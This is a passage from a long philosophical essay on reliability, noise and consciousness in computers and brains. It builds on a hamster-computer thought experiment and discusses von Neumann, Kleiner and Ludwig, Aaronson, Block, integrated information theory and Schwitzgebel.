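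Multiplexing works if each gate's error rate is below about 1.07 per cent. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction in about 3 per cent of operations, but bundles of 10,000 malfunction less than once in a billion. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five millionths of a second. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Increasing the bundle size by a quarter would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

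Von Neumann concluded that multiplexing was impractical with the technology of his day. It would be even less practical with hamsters. Multiplexing with bundles of *N* lines takes about 3*N* gates for each original gate, so a five-gate adder with bundles of 14,000 would need 210,000 gates, and each would still have to work 995 times in 1,000. Every operation would also take three stages instead of one, which would increase its time from ten seconds to thirty.

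Von Neumann thought bundles of around 20,000 were not unreasonable for the brain, whose parts are small and numerous. But according to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was unhappy with the result because he had to assume that neurons were better than they seemed to be.

### Failures that happen together

All these calculations assume that the parts fail independently. Suppose again that each copy of a hamster machine errs in 10 per cent of runs, but that in 1 per cent of runs a slammed door panics the hamsters and every copy gives the wrong answer. A majority of eleven copies is then wrong in about 1 per cent of runs, over thirty times more often than before. A thousand copies would do hardly any better, because they would all panic together, so soundproofing the rooms would help more than adding copies.

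The wiring can also make errors coincide. If one voter's output goes to three places, any mistake in it reaches all three. Von Neumann therefore scrambled the order of the wires in each bundle between stages, so that wires from the same gate would not meet again at the next gate. Without this scrambling, a mistake could go round a loop in the network indefinitely.

In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann had also asked how he could still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whiskey, which were enough to change the thresholds of his neurons (the input each needs before it fires). Alcohol reaches all the neurons at once, so a vote among them would not cancel its effect. McCulloch looked for networks that give the same output when every threshold shifts together. This stability depends on how the neurons are connected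 rather than on how many there are.

Errors in chips are not independent either. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the gates of a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train large AI systems. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it flipped more than one in over 60 per cent of cases, and the corrupted addresses in memory formed regular patterns. A defective chip also tends to repeat the same errors, so running a program twice on it and comparing the answers may not reveal them, and it is better to compare its answer with one from a second chip.

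### How reliable are chips and neurons?

Chips are so reliable that ordinary software does little to check their arithmetic, but they are less reliable than programmers usually assume. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres had manufacturing defects that factory tests had missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 in every million could give wrong answers without any sign of an error.

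Among these bad chips, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. At three billion clock cycles a second, that is one wrong output in about 10¹⁶ cycles. Individual transistors must be far more reliable, since each cycle involves a great many of them. Mitra and colleagues note that errors caused by radiation, which can also occur in sound chips, are much rarer.

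Stored data is also occasionally corrupted. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which researchers wrote about 97 petabytes over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in 800 million.

Even very reliable parts fail often when there are enough of them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 graphics processors, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or once every three hours, although this is only one stoppage per processor every six years. Engineers save the state of such a program at intervals so they can restart it, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* estimates that this takes up 12 to 43 per cent of training time on large systems.

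Neurons are far less reliable than transistors. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the synapse may or may not release a chemical transmitter to the next cell. Estimates of the failure rate vary widely, but many synapses in the brain fail more often than they succeed. Max Nolte and colleagues built a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, and Neuroscience News' *How the brain finds order amidst chaos* reports that random release was critical to the variability of the model's activity.

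Other parts of the neuron can be very precise. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) injected current into single neurons in slices of rat cortex and recorded their spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. They blocked the synapses with drugs so that only the cell's own spike-producing machinery could cause variation.

When a neuron received the same constant current for 0.9 seconds in repeated trials, the number of spikes hardly changed, but their timing became less consistent over the course of each trial. The standard deviation across trials was 0.6 milliseconds for the time of the first spike. By the last spike, it had grown to 31 milliseconds, because small differences in the intervals between spikes had added up.

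Next they used a current that fluctuated irregularly, as the input from many synapses does, and repeated the same fluctuations on each trial. In the best recordings from each cell, nearly all the spikes now came at the same times on every trial, to within about a millisecond. A sharp rise in the current tended to trigger a spike, so the input kept correcting the timing before errors could accumulate. Larger fluctuations made the spikes more reliable, and slower ones made their timing less precise. Channel noise, which comes from the random opening and closing of the pores that carry current through the cell's membrane, also affects reliability. *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons* explains that large fluctuations briefly push the cell's voltage into a range where this noise is weaker.

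The experiment shows how precise the spike-producing mechanism can be, but not how precise a neuron is in a living brain, where its input comes through unreliable synapses. *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Rodriguez-Molina, Aertsen and Heck, 2007) reports similar experiments in which reliability also depended on background noise and on how closely together the inputs arrived.

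A neuron under constant current is quite reliable if the rest of the brain uses the number of its spikes, but not if the brain uses their exact timing. Shadlen and Newsome (1995), in *Is there a signal in the noise?*, asked whether irregular firing in the cortex conveys information or is random variation around a firing rate that carries the message. Until neuroscientists can answer this for a given neuron, they can measure how much its output varies but not how often it makes a mistake.

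### How populations average out noise

If the firing rate is what matters, the brain can reduce noise by averaging over many neurons. Suppose a stimulus makes a neuron fire ten times on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 spikes. If 100 such neurons respond to the same stimulus and their noise is independent, the standard deviation of their average is ten times smaller, at about 0.32. The noise in the average of *N* neurons falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, so making it ten times smaller again would take 10,000 neurons.

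Correlated noise limits this too. If σ is the standard deviation for one neuron and ρ is the correlation between each pair, the standard deviation of the average is

σ√((1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*).

With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of the 100 neurons has a standard deviation of about 1.04, roughly what nine independent neurons would give. Adding more neurons could not bring it below 1.0. Correlations are hard to avoid because neighbouring neurons share much of their input. *Transient Resetting* points out that a common fluctuating current can make neurons fire almost in step even if they are not connected to one another. If the shared fluctuation is noise, averaging cannot remove it.

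An average, unlike a majority vote, preserves a graded quantity, such as the brightness of a light. Von Neumann saw that the proportion of active wires in a bundle could represent a number between 0 and 1. He suspected that the nervous system works partly this way, since the frequency of nerve impulses seemed to represent quantities. He also thought that a brain needs far fewer sequential steps than a computer to solve a comparable problem, so errors would have less chance to build up.

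Using many molecules can also make chemical signals more reliable. In *Exploring Logic Artificial Chemistries*, Teuscher simulated a chemistry that represented a digit by the concentration of a molecule, because a single-molecule signal disappears if that molecule is lost. One reaction kept making more of the molecule and another removed some whenever there was too much, so the concentration soon recovered from disturbances. He concluded that chemical logic can be highly robust, but "at a significant price".

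### Mortal computation

Engineers who use redundancy add extra parts to compensate for the flaws in each one. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022 that a network could instead learn to use its hardware as it is, including its flaws.

A cheap analogue component meant to multiply a signal by an adjustable weight *w* may actually multiply it by *kw*, where *k* is an unmeasured quirk of its manufacture. If the network needs the signal to come out unchanged and *k* is 1.25, training will bring the weight to 0.8, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Copying this weight to a second component whose *k* is 0.8 would reduce the signal to 0.64 of its proper strength. The second component needs a weight of 1.25, which has to be found by training it separately.

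In a network with millions of such quirks, the learned weights are useful only on the device that learned them. Hinton called this *mortal computation* because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Ordinary software is immortal by comparison, since it can run on another chip. A mortal network's function can outlive its device if a second network learns to imitate its answers, but the copy will be approximate.

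*Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains that backpropagation, the usual way of working out how each weight affects the error during training, needs perfect knowledge of the computation the network performs. Nobody has that knowledge for a device whose quirks are unknown. In Hinton's alternative, each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. This doesn't require an exact description of the other layers.

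The main attraction of a device that computes where it stores its weights is that it saves energy. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) reports that moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it, and such a device avoids most of this movement. However, engineers can no longer copy a trained program to millions of machines, as *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) notes.

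Seth claims that software and hardware cannot be separated in a brain. They cannot be fully separated in Hinton's mortal devices either, and such a device could be made of silicon and need not be alive. Ororbia and Friston go further than Hinton and connect intelligence with what a system does to keep itself in existence. But being mortal in Hinton's sense requires much less than being alive, because a program that is lost when its chip breaks does nothing to keep the chip working.

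Kleiner argues that computational functionalists should think experience is a mortal computation. A program consists of basic operations that a processor can perform, so anything that runs the program must be able to perform them. Some animals presumably have experiences but cannot perform any processor's basic operations. If experience is the same computation in every creature that has it, that computation cannot be a program. Kleiner takes this as an initial reason to doubt that present AI systems are conscious, but allows that ordinary computers might somehow carry out mortal computations.

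The argument seems to prove too much. By the same reasoning, addition could not be a program, because a hard-wired adder can add but cannot run programs. Kleiner could reply that the adder and a program that adds carry out different computations. But functionalists could then say the same about the animal and the computer, and look for what matters to experience in some organisation that the two share.

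Keepers of a hamster computer could also fit the program to their animals, for instance by giving slow runners shorter runs. They would need fewer spare hamsters but would have to adjust the building whenever one died. Redundancy would instead require extra animals and time. As long as the gates err rarely enough, and seldom all at once, unreliability increases the resources a computation needs but does not by itself prevent it.

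## Whether noise and unpredictability contribute to mind

Engineers who add redundancy treat every departure from a part's intended role as an error, but some neuroscientists think brains use some of their noise. A few writers go further and suspect that a machine whose parts do exactly what their makers intended could not have experience.

### Three uses for noise

Noise can help a neuron detect a weak signal. For example, a sensory neuron might fire only when its input passes 1.0, while a faint vibration raises the input from 0 to only 0.8 and back. Without noise, the neuron never fires. With random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5, the input passes the threshold about 34 per cent of the time at the peak of the vibration and 2 per cent of the time at the trough, so the firing follows the vibration. Too much noise obscures the signal again. At a standard deviation of 5, the figures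 are 48 and 42 per cent.

Physicists call this effect *stochastic resonance*. In 1993, Douglass and colleagues demonstrated it with sensory hairs from a crayfish's tail. They applied a weak rhythmic movement mixed with random movement, and the neuron's firing followed the rhythm best when the random movement was moderate. Because the experimenters supplied the noise, the result does not show that the neuron's own noise has the same effect. Also, noise helps the neuron in the example only because its threshold is too high. With a threshold of 0.4, it would detect the vibration perfectly without noise.

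Noise also helps animals learn, because they have to try variations to find out which works best. Young zebra finches babble for weeks before they settle on a copy of an adult's song. When neuroscientists temporarily silenced one area of the young birds' forebrain, the songs immediately became much less variable. Much of this variation therefore comes from a particular brain circuit rather than clumsy muscles.

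A third proposal is that brains use noise to represent probabilities. If a shape in the grass has a 30 per cent chance of being a snake, a network could switch at random between "snake" and "stick" and spend 30 per cent of its time on "snake". A unit can do this if it turns on with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ),

where *u* is its total input. An input of −0.85 turns it on about 30 per cent of the time. Researchers who recorded from the visual cortex of ferrets found that, as the animals grew up, its activity in darkness became more like its average activity during natural scenes. That would make sense if the activity in darkness consisted of samples of what the ferret expects to see, though it is indirect evidence, since ordinary development might produce the same resemblance.

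### Noise as the reason experience evolved

In *Noise Robustness and Conscious Supremacy*, Mogi (2026) connects noise with experience. He points out that the effect of one neuron's spikes is lost in the noise after a few synapses, so distant parts of the brain are almost invisible to one another. He compares this to the most energetic cosmic rays, which lose energy over long distances, so astronomers can't use them to observe distant parts of the universe.

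Mogi suggests that consciousness evolved as a way of computing robustly despite this noise. On his account, an experienced quality such as redness corresponds to a pattern spread across many neurons. Sorting noisy activity into distinct qualities would stabilise it, much as a neuron's threshold turns a continuously varying voltage into a spike or no spike. He proposes that brains can therefore do some computations that conventional computers could do in principle but not in a practical amount of time, which he calls *conscious supremacy*. His proposed examples include shifting attention flexibly and coping with unfamiliar situations.

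But sorting noisy signals into distinct kinds does not seem to require experience. Every logic gate does it when it restores a signal, and von Neumann's bundles of wires do it with unreliable parts. Mogi would need to find a task that conscious animals can do with noisy parts but that an unconscious system with equally noisy parts could not do in a reasonable time.

Even if Mogi is right, noise was the problem that experience solved, not a part of experience. He accepts that experience might arise from noiseless processes and suggests that engineers could simulate a noisy system on ordinary graphics processors.

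### Random numbers on a chip

A functionalist can accept that minds need noise and argue that chips can have it too. Programmers usually produce it with a *pseudo-random* generator, a formula whose results look random. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, its output begins 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and repeats after sixteen numbers. Practical generators can have sequences too long for any computer to reach the point where they repeat.

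A chip could use pseudorandom numbers to detect weak signals, explore and sample, because these tasks depend only on how large the noise is, how often each value occurs and whether the noise is unrelated to the signal. Only unpredictability would be lost, because anyone who knows the formula and the starting number can work out every later number.

Engineers can build physical randomness into a chip. One method is to hold a storage circuit at the balance point between its two states and then release it, so that the random motion of electrons determines which state it settles into. In a neuron, however, noise comes from the same pores and synapses that carry its signals. An engineer would have to make the artificial noise vary with the neuron's activity in the same way.

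Another objection concerns chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, describes Landgrebe and Smith's argument that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between brain, body and environment. Engineers design computers to suppress chaos, and a program can only approximate the equations that describe chaos. If a small error doubled every tenth of a second, it would grow about a thousandfold in a second, and a simulated brain would soon behave differently from the original.

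A simulation of a brain only needs to behave in a way that such a brain could have behaved. The original brain would have done something different if one molecule had started in another place, and it would still have had a mind. Programs can also be chaotic even though they run on predictable logic gates. For example, two runs of a weather model drift apart when their starting conditions differ slightly.

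Some equations have solutions that no digital computer can approximate to arbitrary precision, although an analogue device could in theory. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes, nobody has shown that brains solve any of these equations or that experience would require doing so.

### Can experience make a difference on a verified chip?

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, start from the way manufacturers make chips obey their specifications:

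1. Manufacturers design and test processors so that nothing can change the computation they carry out.
2. If experience affects how systems change over time, and an AI system has experience, then something changes that system's computation.
3. AI systems run on processors.
4. So if experience has such effects, AI systems do not have experience.

In *The case for neurons*, a peer-reviewed version of the argument, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) call it a no-go theorem, a proof that certain assumptions rule something out. They do not claim to have shown that experience has such effects.

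They call a property *dynamically relevant* if adding it to a theory changes what the theory predicts. A heavy box in the boot changes how a car corners, but the colour of the seats does not. Let *k*ₜ be the sequence of physical states that a theory without consciousness predicts for a system, and *k*ₘ the sequence that a theory of consciousness predicts. Experience is dynamically relevant if

*k*ₘ ≠ *k*ₜ whenever the system is conscious.

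Engineers simulate a chip's design before manufacture, allowing for quantum effects such as electrons leaking through a transistor's insulation. They then test whether the finished chips meet the specification.

Kleiner and Ludwig assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation and on anything the computation determines. This rules out the reply that experience might move some electrons in a chip without changing any digits. Suppose experience raises a voltage from 3.0 to 3.1 volts, which the next gate treats the same. A chip without the extra 0.1 volts would carry out the same computation, so it would be conscious too. But it would be following the physics that leaves experience out, which no conscious system can do if experience is dynamically relevant. The contradiction means that neither chip is conscious.

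Computational functionalists accept the assumption about computation, but others need not. Someone who thinks silicon might have the causal powers Searle had in mind could say that a chip has experiences that never affect its digits. The proof therefore counts against minds that depend on programs but leaves open whether silicon could have experience in some other way.

The claim about testing is also weaker than it looks. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, about 3 × 10³⁸, so engineers can check only a tiny fraction of additions. They also check chips by running test programs, and experience might occur only when a chip runs some other program. Kleiner and Ludwig answer that the gaps in testing are mostly random, whereas the effects of experience should be systematic. That is a good answer for manufacturing defects, but tests could miss a systematic effect that occurs only with an untested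 program.

Signal restoration supports their claim better, because it works whatever program is running. To change the computation, experience would have to push a voltage from one range to the other, and there is no evidence that it does.

#### What "makes a difference" means for a physicalist

The more serious problem is what it means to make a difference. Suppose pain is a pattern of brain activity, as many physicalists believe. Without that pattern, a person would not pull their hand off a hot stove, so pain makes a difference in the ordinary sense. But a complete physical theory already covers the neurons in the pattern and predicts the movement, so adding pain to the theory would not change the prediction. A chess program's plan to attack the queen also affects its next move in the ordinary sense, even though every logic gate follows its specification.

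Kleiner and Ludwig think a physicalist can accept dynamical relevance, because a theory that leaves out consciousness need not be complete. For example, some neuroscientists identify consciousness with a *global workspace*, a network that makes information available throughout the brain. If a theory of the brain leaves out the workspace, adding it changes the theory's predictions.

This does not save the proof, which also requires experience to be dynamically relevant at the level of fundamental physics. Kleiner and Ludwig get to that level by assuming that the physical and neuroscientific theories they use for comparison make the same predictions. But fundamental physics includes the neurons in the workspace, so its predictions differ from those of a theory that leaves them out. The proof therefore works only if experience makes matter depart from what fundamental physics predicts. Strong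 emergence in which the whole has its own power over its parts would have that result, but most physicalists reject it.

Kleiner and Ludwig defend dynamical relevance by pointing to experiments in which people press a button when they consciously see something. If experience made no difference to the button press, we could learn nothing about experience from the experiment. They are right that experience must make some difference, but if seeing is a brain process, the button press can depend on it without any departure from physics.

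They also conclude that when an AI system claims to be conscious, its being conscious cannot be the cause of the claim. This too holds only for the stronger kind of difference. If experience were a computation, it could cause the claim, just as the chess program's plan causes a move.

#### Whether random-number hardware escapes the argument

Kleiner and Ludwig allow that a deterministic system could have experience, as long as nobody has forced it to follow a specification that ignores experience, so they do not object to chips for being deterministic.

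Kleiner and Ludwig argue that experience could help to select the digits produced by a physical random-number generator, since the specification leaves the next digit open, but could not change their probabilities. They doubt that this would be enough. If experience made 55 per cent of the digits 1s, a test of 1,000 digits would find about 550 1s instead of the expected 500, a difference of more than three standard deviations.

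A subtler influence could keep the totals of 1s and 0s equal by producing a 1 whenever the system wanted to turn left and a 0 whenever it wanted to turn right. Engineers who tested the generator by itself would not notice, because the pattern would appear only when they compared its digits with what the program was doing. Physical generators therefore leave a small gap in the argument, which pseudo-random numbers avoid because their formula and starting number determine every digit.

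### Copying and predicting a brain

In *Can computers become conscious?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that people can copy a program, move it to another machine and run it again with one thing changed, but nobody knows how to do any of this with a brain. He asks whether it is possible even in principle.

Whether a brain can be copied depends on how much detail the copy needs. If the connections between neurons and their strengths are enough, future engineers might be able to record them. If the copy has to match the brain's exact quantum state, the *no-cloning theorem* makes this impossible.

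The proof of the theorem is short. A quantum bit can be 0, 1 or a combination of both, which we can write as 0 + 1 if we ignore a scaling factor. Suppose that a machine copies bits onto a blank, so that 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11. Quantum mechanics requires the machine to treat a combination as the sum of its parts, so 0 + 1 becomes 00 + 11. Two separate copies would instead be

(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11,

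which is a different state. No machine can therefore copy every quantum state.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) looks for a stronger kind of unpredictability than chance. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probabilities exactly. He calls a system's behaviour *Knightian*, a term from economics, if an outsider cannot even give reliable probabilities for it. He doubts that the weather is Knightian. A butterfly might determine whether there is a storm in Shanghai next year, but it would hardly change a forecast of a 23 per cent chance. But in a brain, one neuron on the verge of firing could conceivably tip a life-changing decision.

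Aaronson's tentative explanation is that some microscopic physical conditions have gone unmeasured since the early universe, and that brains amplify them. The conditions have to be that old because anyone who knew all the physical causes of a decision could predict it. He is sceptical of the idea himself, but points out that it would be proved wrong if outsiders could predict people as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator.

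Aaronson asks whether anyone could predict a person completely, including the decisions that matter most. Everyday predictability does not answer this question. He once wrote a simple program that correctly guessed which of two keys a person would press next about 70 per cent of the time.

#### Free will, identity and experience

Aaronson's idea mainly concerns free will. He regards Knightian unpredictability as necessary for free will but not sufficient, because being hard to predict does not make a choice one's own. A physicalist who thinks that acting freely means acting on one's own reasons can deny that unpredictability is necessary at all.

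The idea also bears on personal identity. If engineers could send a perfect copy of someone to Mars, they would have to decide what to do with the person left on Earth, but the problem does not arise if nobody can make such a copy. Aaronson also thinks that deleting five of ten identical copies of an AI program would be more like assault than murder, because what made the program an individual would survive in the others.

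In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson extends the idea to experience, suggesting that a conscious system might have to amplify these unmeasured conditions as well as carry out the right computation. His main reason is that copying leads to puzzles. If hardware runs an AI program three times and takes a majority vote, are there three experiences or one? Could a huge table of prepared answers have experiences, even if nobody looked anything up? If nothing that can be copied is conscious, these questions disappear.

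That makes the idea attractive but is not evidence for it. A patient's pain at the dentist is just as real when everyone in the room can predict it. If physicists discovered that brains can be copied after all, giving up the theory would be far more reasonable than concluding that nobody had ever been in pain. Aaronson is also cautious in practice, and says he would not delete the last copy of an AI program.

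### An obedient and an erratic hamster machine

Suppose keepers build two hamster computers from the same circuit diagram. In one, the hamsters are so well trained that a gate fails once in a million steps. In the other, hamsters fall asleep unpredictably, and a gate fails five times in a hundred steps.

If the erratic machine has enough spare gates to compensate for its errors, it runs the same program as the other machine, and a functionalist has no reason to think that their minds differ. Without the spare gates, its errors build up until it loses its cognitive capacities. A functionalist would then expect it to lose any experience that depended on those capacities.

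Random faults in a computer's logic gates would be a poor substitute for useful neural noise, because they would disrupt every gate, including those doing exact arithmetic. A computer with reliable gates could do better by drawing random digits from a separate physical source wherever the program needed them.

Kleiner and Ludwig's argument has different implications for the obedient and erratic machines. They apply it only to processors, but the same reasoning would cover an obedient machine whose keepers tested every gate and replaced any hamster that disobeyed. If experience has to alter the course of a computation, it could not do so in that machine. It might in the erratic one, but a hamster napping after a meal is not evidence that the computer as a whole feels anything.

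Aaronson's suggestion also distinguishes the two machines, because anyone with the diagram could copy the obedient one and predict what it would do, whereas a nap in the erratic one might depend on a microscopic event in a hamster's brain. The erratic machine might therefore meet one of his conditions for experience, though he does not think that condition is enough.

Aaronson discusses a similar case, in which an AI program uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to choose between equally good options. It seems absurd that disconnecting the gerbil could take away the program's freedom, and he considers this the most serious objection to his idea. He replies that the gerbil is separate from the program's intelligence, whereas a brain's noise may be inseparable from its thinking.

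The erratic hamsters are harder to disconnect than the gerbil because they are the machine's gates. But the keepers could replace each hamster with a mechanical flap that stuck just as often, and the machine would compute as well as before. If they added spare gates instead, the machine would be almost as predictable as the obedient one.

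## When the parts have minds of their own

A mechanical flap can do a hamster's job in a logic gate, but it doesn't feel hunger or fear. Hamsters, unlike transistors, presumably feel both, so a computer made of a million hamsters contains a million minds before it runs any program. The computer as a whole might also have a mind. The hamsters' minds might form part of that mind, prevent it from existing, or have nothing to do with it.

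### Computers made of people

In *The Game* (1961), a short story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 young mathematicians gather in a stadium, each given a simple rule, such as adding their own number to any number they hear and passing on the result. For four hours they call out ones and zeros without knowing why. The next day their professor tells them they were acting as the parts of a Soviet computer, the Ural, and had translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them speaks. The last word was garbled, apparently because one student got bored and went home early.

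The professor concludes that machines cannot think. A young mathematician objects that nobody said a single neuron has thoughts, since a thought is the joint product of many neurons. The professor asks whether the air in the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts", and the mathematician sits down. He could have replied that no neuron in a Portuguese speaker's head understands Portuguese, so the parts' lack of understanding is no evidence that the whole doesn't understand. The professor also calls thinking a higher form of the motion of living matter, but the switches in his computer were living matter too.

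Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) describes a stronger case, because its machine has the functional organisation of a whole person. Two-way radios connect the billion people of China to one another and to an artificial body. Each person carries out one line of a machine table like those in Putnam's theory. If input 17 arrives while a satellite display shows the letter G, for example, one person's whole job might be to send output 191 and change the letter to M. For an hour, the body responds to everything just as you would. In later versions, each person usually plays a neuron.

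Functionalism implies that this system has your mental states, including any pain you would be in. Block thought it was at least initially doubtful that the system would feel anything. If a system can be in the functional state that functionalism identifies with pain and still feel nothing, then pain is not that state. Block called this the *absent qualia argument*. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience.

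A billion people would be far too few for a table. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put the minimum at 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A table needs a line for every combination of state and input, and 100 million on-off signals have about that many combinations. Nobody has reliable intuitions about such a crowd. But this problem applies only to the table, and if each person imitated one neuron instead, 86 billion people might be enough.

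Block conceded that intuition is a poor guide, since a lump of grey tissue does not look capable of feeling either. He answered that we know brains can have experiences, because we have brains and experiences ourselves, but we have no such knowledge about crowds. He added that people designed the system to copy our winces, so the design explains its wincing better than pain does. These are good points, and they apply to silicon as much as to hamsters. However, they only remove reasons for thinking that the machine has a mind, without showing that it lacks one.

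Block also imagined an X-ray revealing thousands of trained fleas in his own head, each carrying out a line of his table. He could not decide whether he would still know for certain that he had experiences. If he did have them, he said, he would be an example of the thing he doubted, so merely imagining the case proves nothing. That is fair, but the fleas do weaken the intuition behind his argument, because few people who saw such an X-ray would conclude that they had never felt anything.

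### Putnam's exclusion clause

Putnam's 1967 theory of pain already had a clause that would exclude machines like these. Under this clause, nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation that pain requires. Putnam said he included it to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain, and he gave no other argument for it.

Block thought the clause was arbitrary and hard to state properly. If it rules out only systems made entirely of parts with minds, it doesn't rule out the hamster computer, which also contains doors and levers. If it rules out any system with even one such part, it implies that a pregnant woman cannot feel pain, and neither can someone with a sentient parasite. Block's best version rules out a system only if its parts with minds are crucial to giving it the organisation that pain requires. This version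 would rule out the hamster computer.

He then described a case in which even this version gives the wrong answer. People much smaller than our elementary particles live in a distant part of the universe. They build spaceships about the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that the ships behave exactly like those particles. Together, the ships make up what looks like ordinary carbon and oxygen. You settle there without knowing this, eat the local plants and breathe the local air. After a few years, your body consists mainly of these ships, but your synapses work as they always did. The clause implies that you would feel no pain, though Block saw no reason to think you would feel any less than before.

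The clause also fits badly with the rest of functionalism. Suppose a hamster computer ran a program sufficient for pain. Under Putnam's clause, the machine would feel no pain as long as hamsters worked its gates. If its keepers replaced all the hamsters with flaps, the same program would produce pain. A theory on which only organisation matters should not distinguish between the two machines.

Block suggested that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. In the spaceship case, nothing changes above the level of microphysics, and no psychologist or neurophysiologist could detect a difference in you. The population of China shares only a machine table with you. A hamster computer built to a chip's circuit diagram and the chip itself are both more like the population of China than like you in the spaceship case.

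### The exclusion rule of integrated information theory

A more elaborate rule against minds within minds comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* (IIT). In IIT, a system's integrated information, written Φ, measures how far its causal powers go beyond those of its parts. The system's present state makes some past and future states more likely than others. To calculate Φ, a theorist divides the system where the division changes these likelihoods least and measures that change. If nothing changes, Φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience.

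Part of a brain, the whole brain, and the brain together with the body may all have some Φ. The exclusion rule says that among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. According to *Consciousness* (2014), a paper setting out the theory, if elements A, B and C are connected, the trio ABC and the pairs AB, AC and BC cannot all be conscious at once. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) applies the rule to people. Your brain almost certainly integrates information with your body, but some region of the brain integrates more information without the body, so the body is not part of the conscious system.

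*Consciousness* gives two reasons for the rule, but neither is convincing. The first is that each of us has a single, definite experience, without a simultaneous second one that lacks, say, the colour. But if some of your neurons also belonged to a smaller mind, you would not notice, because its experiences would not be yours. The second is that a neuron's effects would count twice if they contributed to two overlapping systems. But when a hamster presses a lever with its paw, both the hamster and the paw press the lever, and it still moves only once. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes that early versions of IIT allowed conscious systems to overlap, so the theory can be stated without the rule.

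The hamster computer contains its hamsters' brains, so under the rule, the computer and a hamster's brain can't both be conscious. Neurons in a hamster's brain affect one another through dense connections many times a second. Hamsters in different gates affect one another only through doors and levers, about once every ten seconds, and disconnecting one hamster would change little elsewhere. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for anything so large, but each hamster's brain would almost certainly have a higher Φ than the computer. IIT would then imply that the hamsters are conscious and the computer is not.

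Treating each hamster as a single unit that is either at the end of its run or not would not help. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) explains that IIT allows many small parts to form one larger unit, but conscious systems still cannot overlap. If the keepers replaced the hamsters with flaps, the machine would lose its strongest rivals for consciousness. It might then have a trace of consciousness, because IIT allows small amounts even in some simple systems. So under IIT, as under Putnam's clause, a machine could gain a mind when the parts that have minds are removed.

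### Conscious nations

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, attacks the exclusion rule by imagining an enormous election. As the number of voters and ballot measures grows, the electorate as a whole integrates more information. Under the rule, if it integrated more than a human brain does, every voter would lose consciousness. A single postal vote could trigger this, and the voters would go on talking about their feelings as before. The same could happen in a hamster computer if its keepers kept adding levers. Eventually one more lever would end the experience of every animal in the building, although they would all still run for their food.

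Defenders of IIT accept sudden changes of this kind. *Consciousness* predicts that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, one experience would at some moment split into two. Patients whose brain halves have been surgically separated seem in some ways to have two minds, but this does not show that the change would be sudden. Cutting connections inside a head also seems more likely to affect experience than counting a postal vote.

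Schwitzgebel's own argument goes in the opposite direction. It is addressed to materialists, who think that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised:

1. Materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious, since their brains are much like ours.
2. They should also accept consciousness in aliens that behave as we do but have very different bodies.
3. Some possible aliens of this kind are groups of smaller creatures, so a group can be conscious.
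4. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains special, to at least the degree that a rabbit has them.
5. So the United States is probably conscious.

The third step relies on the "antheads", imaginary visitors that look like woolly mammoths. They make friends, hold political office and love Shakespeare, though they think about ten times more slowly than we do. Each one's head and hump contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own tiny nervous system, but none knows anything about Shakespeare. People who had worked with antheads for years would find it hard to stop believing that these colleagues were conscious just because of what was in their heads.

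For the fourth step, Schwitzgebel compares the flow of information in a brain and a country. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells detect comes from other people's actions, the country also has 10¹⁴ connections. It also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example by holding a census. Schwitzgebel asks whether it really shows less coordination and intelligence than a hamster.

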